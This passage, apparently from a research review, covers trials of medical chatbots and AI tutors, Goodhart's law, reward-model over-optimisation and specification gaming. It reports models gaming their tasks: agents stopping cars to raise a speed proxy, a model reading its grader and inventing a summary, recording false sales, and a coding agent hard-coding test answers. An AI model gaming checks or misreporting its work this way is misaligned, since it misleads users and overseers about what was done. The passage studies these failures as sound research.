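The closest thing to a repeat is a trial of 6,360 people that Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran in China between April and July 2025. According to its listing on Veeva, the trial compared people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, on both diagnosis and choice of care. Its results do not seem to be public yet. Without a trial like this on a 2026 model, it is hard to say how much of the problem remains.

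The user's own knowledge probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. Medical students may know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to reject. But the trial was small, and differences in the cases or the model could also explain the much better result.

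### When help gets in the way of learning

A patient needs the right decision now, but a student who gets help with a maths problem needs to be able to solve the next one alone. Help can improve *assisted performance* (how well someone does a task with the system) while reducing *retained skill* (how well they do it later without the system), because people learn partly by struggling through a problem themselves.

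*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than other students but did worse on later exams taken without it. This is much like the surrogate paradox, because students with higher practice marks normally get higher exam marks, but the chatbot raised practice marks and lowered exam marks. A version that gave only guidance, as a tutor would, avoided the harm.

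But restricting the help isn't always better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. An AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than students who first had to read on their own.

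### Three trials of AI tutors

Three larger trials from 2026 put AI tutors into ordinary courses, with very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons. The feature mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

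The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which looks large partly because typical progress there is slow. Students who were already good at maths gained most. The estimates imply that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

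Oreopoulos and Low spent two school years studying students at 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in maths and already attended short remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, the students spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, where the AI tutor Khanmigo was one click away. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in most of the schools included other maths software. The students with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year on the district's regular maths test. About the same gain would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

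The third trial took place at the University of Maryland, whose provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their classes. The trial included 2,379 students. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

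| | Who directed the use | How much students used the AI | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, as part of lessons | About 15 hours on average | Independent maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Mostly the students, during set sessions | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 per year |
| Maryland | Students, if they wished | About 15% ever used it | Final course grade | −0.37 |

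### Why did the results differ?

Students used the AI most where a teacher made it part of the lesson. Typically, only about 5 percent of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend, which researchers call the "five-percent problem". In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students completed the 12 hours Google had asked for. In Tennessee, 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo, but in the second year the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions where they got something wrong. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the researchers saw no change in how much students used Khanmigo. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use it as a good tutor.

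So the Tennessee result is weak evidence of what Khanmigo does for students who talk to it. When students take part, an AI tutor can apparently teach well. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring on material from the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam, and reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.

Low use also makes the Maryland result hard to attribute to the AI itself. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it just once. If those students accounted for the whole drop in grades, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1 percent. Something else probably explains much of the difference. With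 only 15 instructors in each group, those with the assistant may by chance have marked more strictly or used the course website less. Offering an official AI tool may also have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which the trial's usage records would not show.

The trials also measured different things. A final course grade usually combines exams with homework and participation, so it can fall because students hand in less work, even if they learn just as much. It can also hide a loss of skill if students do the homework with AI. The two school trials used separate maths tests, which are a better measure of what students learned. The Sierra Leone test followed the curriculum of the lessons, while the Tennessee test covered maths more broadly, which may have made gains in Tennessee harder to detect.

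The AI's benefit also depended on what students had without it. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the control classes had ordinary lessons. The Tennessee control group already had small remedial classes and often adaptive software, so a new tool could add less.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports the idea that instructors' involvement helps. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and scores, mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams, rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial didn't compare these tools with ready-made ones, so the instructors' designs may not be the reason for the gain. Still, the result is further evidence that AI doesn't inevitably harm university students' learning.

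### Testing the person

Testers could measure both kinds of benefit by giving people two tasks. One group does the first task with the system while a control group does it the usual way. Later, both groups do a similar task without the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students with an AI tutor score 80 on practice problems and a control group scores 65. A month later, without the tutor, the tutored students score 55 and the control group scores 60. The practice scores alone would make the tutor look successful. Comparing the tutored students' scores with and without the tutor would make it look even better, because they score 25 points lower without it. Only the later comparison with the control group shows that the tutored students learned less.

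Whether people most need to perform well with an AI system or to build their own skill depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to call an ambulance needs to make a good decision with the chatbot's help, and may never face the same problem again. A student needs to learn the skill. A doctor who uses an AI system every day mainly needs to perform well with it, but also needs enough skill to notice its mistakes and to work when it is unavailable.

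The second test should come late enough to show what people have retained. In a smaller experiment with one class, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The Sierra Leone trial tested students at the end of the eight weeks, so it doesn't show whether their gains lasted.

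Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public. This needn't be very expensive. They paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in their analysis, although that leaves out recruitment fees and the researchers' time. Measuring retained skill costs more, because researchers have to find the same people again weeks or months later.

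## What happens when a system is trained to maximise the proxy?

The drug encainide was judged by a surrogate, the number of extra heartbeats, but it suppressed them because of its chemistry and would have done so even if nobody had counted them. How an AI system behaves, by contrast, depends partly on the measurement, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone. A test that tracked real benefits in earlier systems can therefore stop tracking them once developers train a system on it.

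### Picking the highest score

Even without training, picking whatever scores best usually gives less than the score promises. Imagine that a company drafts many replies to a customer and sends the one that a grader scores highest. Each score is the reply's true value plus an independent error. Across replies, both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A reply that scores 3 then has an expected true value of only 1.5. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. More generally,

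expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error had three times the variance of the value, a reply scoring 3 would be worth 0.75 on average. Selecting by score still helps. With equal variances, the top scorer among 1,000 replies would typically score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3, compared with 0 for an average reply and about 3.2 for the most valuable reply of the 1,000.

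This fairly reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that the grader is exact, except that one reply in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. If the company sends only replies above some minimum score, their average true value is:

| Minimum score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 |

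Replies that deserve a score above 5 are so rare that almost all the replies scoring above 5 do so because they contain the phrase. When the company raises its minimum score from 2 to 5, it goes from sending good replies to sending average ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to that of a randomly chosen option. If the error is instead light-tailed but still independent, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the expected true value keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case, where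 the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's. Among the top scorers, higher scores then go with lower true value.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available models that grade text, mostly by examining their scores for tens of thousands of random or AI-written passages. Most of the scores were close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of the true value, which the researchers doubt. A grader might score excellent and terrible replies exactly but middling ones erratically. Extremely high scores would then nearly always belong to middling replies that the grader had greatly overrated.

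### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

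- *Regressional:* choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error, as with the reply that scores 3 and is worth 1.5.
- *Extremal:* very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the score may no longer be related to the goal in the usual way.
- *Causal:* acting on the score can break its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them.
- *Adversarial:* someone with different aims exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

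*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the regressional version is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount the score. The extremal version is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal may look sound until optimisation pushes the system outside the range where anyone has checked it.

### More capable agents, worse results

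Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. In four simulated environments, an AI agent drove some of the cars on a road network, set restrictions during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for each environment, with nine proxies in total. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured the true reward those agents earned.

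The proxies had three kinds of flaw. *Misweighting* means counting the right things in the wrong proportions, such as penalising hard acceleration too little. An *ontological* error means using a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. An error of *scope* means measuring only part of the system, such as the speed of cars near one junction.

In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a busy highway from a side road. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge smoothly, slowing the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged.

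That scored well because keeping one car stopped can raise the average speed of all the cars. In a made-up example, if ten highway cars let another car merge and all eleven then travel at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If the eleventh car stays put, the other ten can travel at 60 km/h, and the average is 600/11, or about 55 km/h. The proxy has improved even though the eleventh driver never reaches their destination.

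Pan and colleagues increased the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. The proxy reward generally rose, while the true reward fell in five of the nine cases:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
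| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes |

The sudden drops are the most worrying result. A developer who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen them merge properly and could not have predicted from the trend that a somewhat larger agent would stop its car.

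Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed about the same and their true reward fell. In Riverraid, the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no trouble in larger agents, but training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

It is debatable whether all five cases count as failures. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the public could see a problem. The larger diabetes agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wanted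 the cheapest treatment. Many people would prefer the larger agents in both cases, but the larger agents' behaviour in the traffic example is much harder to defend.

The proxies were not obviously bad either. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across repeated runs of the same agent in all but one of the cases they checked. Some of the agents still did worse on the true reward as they grew larger. As with tumour shrinkage and survival, a correlation across individual cases was not enough to ensure that improving one would improve the other. The correlation describes how an agent already behaves, and training can change that behaviour.

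### Over-optimising a reward model

T-Tech wrote the reward for its support agent as a formula. Developers often use a *reward model* instead. They train this second AI model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the main model to score well with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

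Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

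They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their answers differ more. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

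best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly further optimisation makes them worse. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

For example, in best-of-*n* sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. With about 24 million answers, d reaches 4 and the gold score is back to 0, no better than taking the model's first answer, even though the proxy score has kept rising throughout.

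Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced these curves, because they would only have slowed the improvement. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mostly extremal. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Kwa and colleagues expected no decline from light-tailed, independent errors, so they suggest that the errors in these reward models probably weren't independent of quality.

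Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the answers got worse. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. But a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. That seems to conflict with Pan's results, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

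An obvious response to these curves is to stop training early. Developers can do this only if they know roughly where quality peaks. The proxy score doesn't show that, so they need some independent measurements of quality during training.

They can also update the reward model during training, using fresh judgements of the answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the journey into k equal stages with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

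β × d × log k

So updating helps most when over-optimisation is severe (a large β) or training goes a long way (a large d). But each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each further update helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

The same rise and fall appears in training methods that skip a separate reward model and learn directly from people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits those methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no precise law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve, and proposes a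 theory that treats the amount of data and the distance from the original model separately.

All of Gao's results concern how well a small model imitates a larger "gold" model. If people prefer answers that merely look right, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward the wrong thing. The experiment couldn't detect that kind of error because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

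### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model, because the reward model should be most reliable for answers like those it learned from. In Gao's experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

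Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed errors, even a very strict limit on KL divergence may not help. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers fools the grader, and each of these scores 10,000 points. If a new model gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 points, but it is no more useful. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006, about a thirtieth of the 0.19 produced by always choosing the better of two answers.

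The researchers searched one of the public reward models for such jackpots and found none. The highest-scoring texts they found earned only modest rewards, and a normal model would almost never write them. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule jackpots out. Capping the reward would remove the problem, but it can create another. For example, an AI trader with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

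Developers can also look for misbehaviour by comparing a model with a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried this in their traffic and COVID simulations, measuring how differently agents acted from a smaller agent known to behave acceptably. On the easiest task, the best detectors rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. An agent may also act differently because it is better, so a difference doesn't prove misbehaviour.

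### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make things worse. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies (rules for how to act) that they rank in opposite orders. With J₁ and J₂ for the average rewards that a policy earns under each function, this means that for some policies π and π′,

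J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot will never prefer a result the owner likes less, as long as it follows a fixed list of rooms.

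This changes when a robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, which scores 1 point on the two-room proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom on a random 60 percent of days and does nothing on the rest, which is worth 1.2 points on average on both measures. The second robot scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

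Skalse and colleagues proved that when the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two gives every policy the same reward. This holds even if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. If the robot must choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, apart from trivial cases.

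Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never produce. Their theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, but it doesn't show how often hacking happens. They recommend training a system with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the result before anyone relies on it.

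*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, in which a system optimised for a proxy is hacking if it does worse on the true reward than some base policy. For example, a self-driving car would be hacking its reward if it did worse than a typical human driver. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker standard and proves that, under certain assumptions, correcting a reward with feedback can rule out such hacking.

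### Goals left out of the proxy

Some of what people care about is hard to measure, so proxies often leave it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this omission is harmful. In the paper's example, a website's owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's total value is the sum of these four quantities, but users have limited attention, so the sum of the quantities' squares cannot exceed 100.

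Suppose a site's revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total value of 17.6. The owner tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. At first this improves the site, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 if all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0, which leaves the site with a total value of 14.1, less than it had at the start.

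In this example the loss has a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it can be as large as you like under these assumptions:

- People want more of everything on the full list, but more of any one thing uses up a limited resource.
- Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, for instance because each extra unit brings less benefit or costs more.
- At least one of the omitted things can fall very low.
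- The system pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy.

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid. People could regularly update the proxy so that it contains whatever would currently do the most good for the resources used. In the example, the owner would drop revenue and engagement from the proxy once they reached 5. This is sure to work only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy. Another solution is to make the system leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, but that is difficult when nobody has listed those things.

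*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that was trying to improve how a system sorted items into a hierarchy of groups. Its score depended on how coherent the groups were. The agent raised the score by making more and smaller groups, until the lower levels of the hierarchy consisted of single items and the result was useless. The developers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of the missing goal, so the agent no longer ignored it. Even so, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria for a usable result, apparently because the criteria conflicted.

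In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a very capable system pursuing almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes will cause catastrophe, which they define as a result much worse than an agent acting without any knowledge would achieve. Writing an objective that avoids this would take an impractical amount of information. However, limiting the system's capability by the right amount would prevent catastrophe and produce something valuable, much like stopping at the peak of Gao's curve. They assume that the agent finds the best way to pursue its objective, which no existing system does in a complex environment.

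### Reasoning models

Unlike the agents in Pan's experiments, which had no information about the world outside their simulations, today's language models can read their instructions and infer how they will be graded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether such models exploit flaws in their tasks. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want.

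In one setting, the model works in customer support and must end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. A model games this task if it shares the link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones. A company that judged the model by its ratings would see them rise even though no customer was better off. In another setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading program checks only the format, so a made-up summary passes. Other settings let the model reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale, or pass a faulty programming test by writing code that produces the wrong answer the test expects.

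Every model gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with extra reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings, which resemble the problems used in training, and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the models without the extra training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

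Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested gamed the tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference could have been due to chance. The two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning.

Simple precautions helped. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the share that invented a summary fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 percent. Telling models not to use a particular trick almost eliminated false sales, but had less effect on the faulty programming tests. Such instructions would probably work less well in practice, because developers can only forbid tricks they have thought of.

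*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research and proposes a common explanation. People's goals have many aspects, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem can't distinguish a valid proof from an invented one. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. The paper describes four levels of exploitation, from superficial features such as length and flattery, through faked reasoning and manipulation of the grader, to tampering with the tests.

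Wang and colleagues' explanation is a hypothesis that organises earlier findings, and their survey doesn't test it directly. They argue that a model and its grader can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots, which is a problem for the idea of updating the reward. Gao's estimate of the benefit of retraining assumed that each new reward model would be as hard to exploit as the last.

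### Do more capable models understand what people want?

A more capable model may be better at working out what its developers meant, which could offset its greater ability to exploit mistakes. Some of the evidence fits this. Gao's larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. In Riverraid, agents were trained to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to score points. Larger agents flew more skilfully and also scored more points. Simple instructions worked in the tests of reasoning models, which suggests that those models can often do what people want when told explicitly.

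A model can recognise the gap between the task and the score and still exploit it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it was meant to summarise was missing, read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Models with extra reasoning training were also more likely to mention that they could get a high score without knowing what the task was. Knowing what people want helps only if training also makes the model likely to act on it, and rewarding a made-up summary makes that less likely.

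None of these studies measures whether a model understands what the user wants separately from whether it acts on that understanding. Researchers could ask each model, in a separate conversation, what the user would want in each setting, and then compare its answers with what it does when it is being scored. If more capable models describe the user's wishes more accurately but game the tasks just as often, better understanding alone will not solve the problem.

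## Is code that passes its tests the code that was wanted?

Extra training made reasoning models game their tasks more often, and the increase was largest in programming. Programming is also the field where developers rely most on automatic tests to train and judge AI systems. A test runs a program on some input and checks the result, so grading a million attempts takes little effort. Experts also read code before they use it, so researchers can compare the test results with an expert's judgement.

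### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each is based on a real report of a bug or missing feature that programmers later dealt with. An AI agent gets the report and the old code and writes a change. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

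The maintainers of an open-source project apply a different standard. They read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent, partly because reviewers differ about finishing touches, though on average they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore treated a 68 percent acceptance rate as a perfect score, so a model with a rate of 34 percent would score 50 out of 100.

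On that scale, the models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

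Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may satisfy the person who reported the bug, but the maintainers will have to read and modify it for years, and the tests don't measure how hard that will be. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but many of its failures were only in quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

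METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. A change rejected for its style might have needed only a few more minutes' work, and better instructions might have prevented the rejection. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the gap look too large. On the other hand, METR told them not to reject a change for lacking tests of its own, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

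The study shows more about what a benchmark score means than about what the models could do with help. METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. It was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are short.

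### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail code that does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore flawed, though the 59.4 percent rate may not hold for the rest because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for the model.

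The most common flaw was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

A model can pass such a test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it recalled the unstated requirement from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Scores could therefore rise because models program better or because they recall more of the answers.

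Tests that wrongly reject good code probably don't explain METR's result. METR asked maintainers to review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one problem. Correcting for this barely altered the gap.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70 percent, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks.

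### When the agent can see the tests

The agents in METR's study couldn't see the tests. Many developers instead give an agent the tests and let it keep working until the code passes, which turns the tests into a target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this practice on 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating system.

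Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might combine two tables and another might group the rows of a single table, while a held-out test does both in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification already says that users will combine the features. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two scores as their measure of reward hacking:

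gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were often far lower. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap between the two scores of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps than weaker ones, but every model had a gap.

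The problem was worse in longer programs. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so some long programs turned out well and some short ones badly.

The most blatant case was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then recognised each test program and looked up the answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones.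 The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because the other version had a higher visible score.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't fit together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

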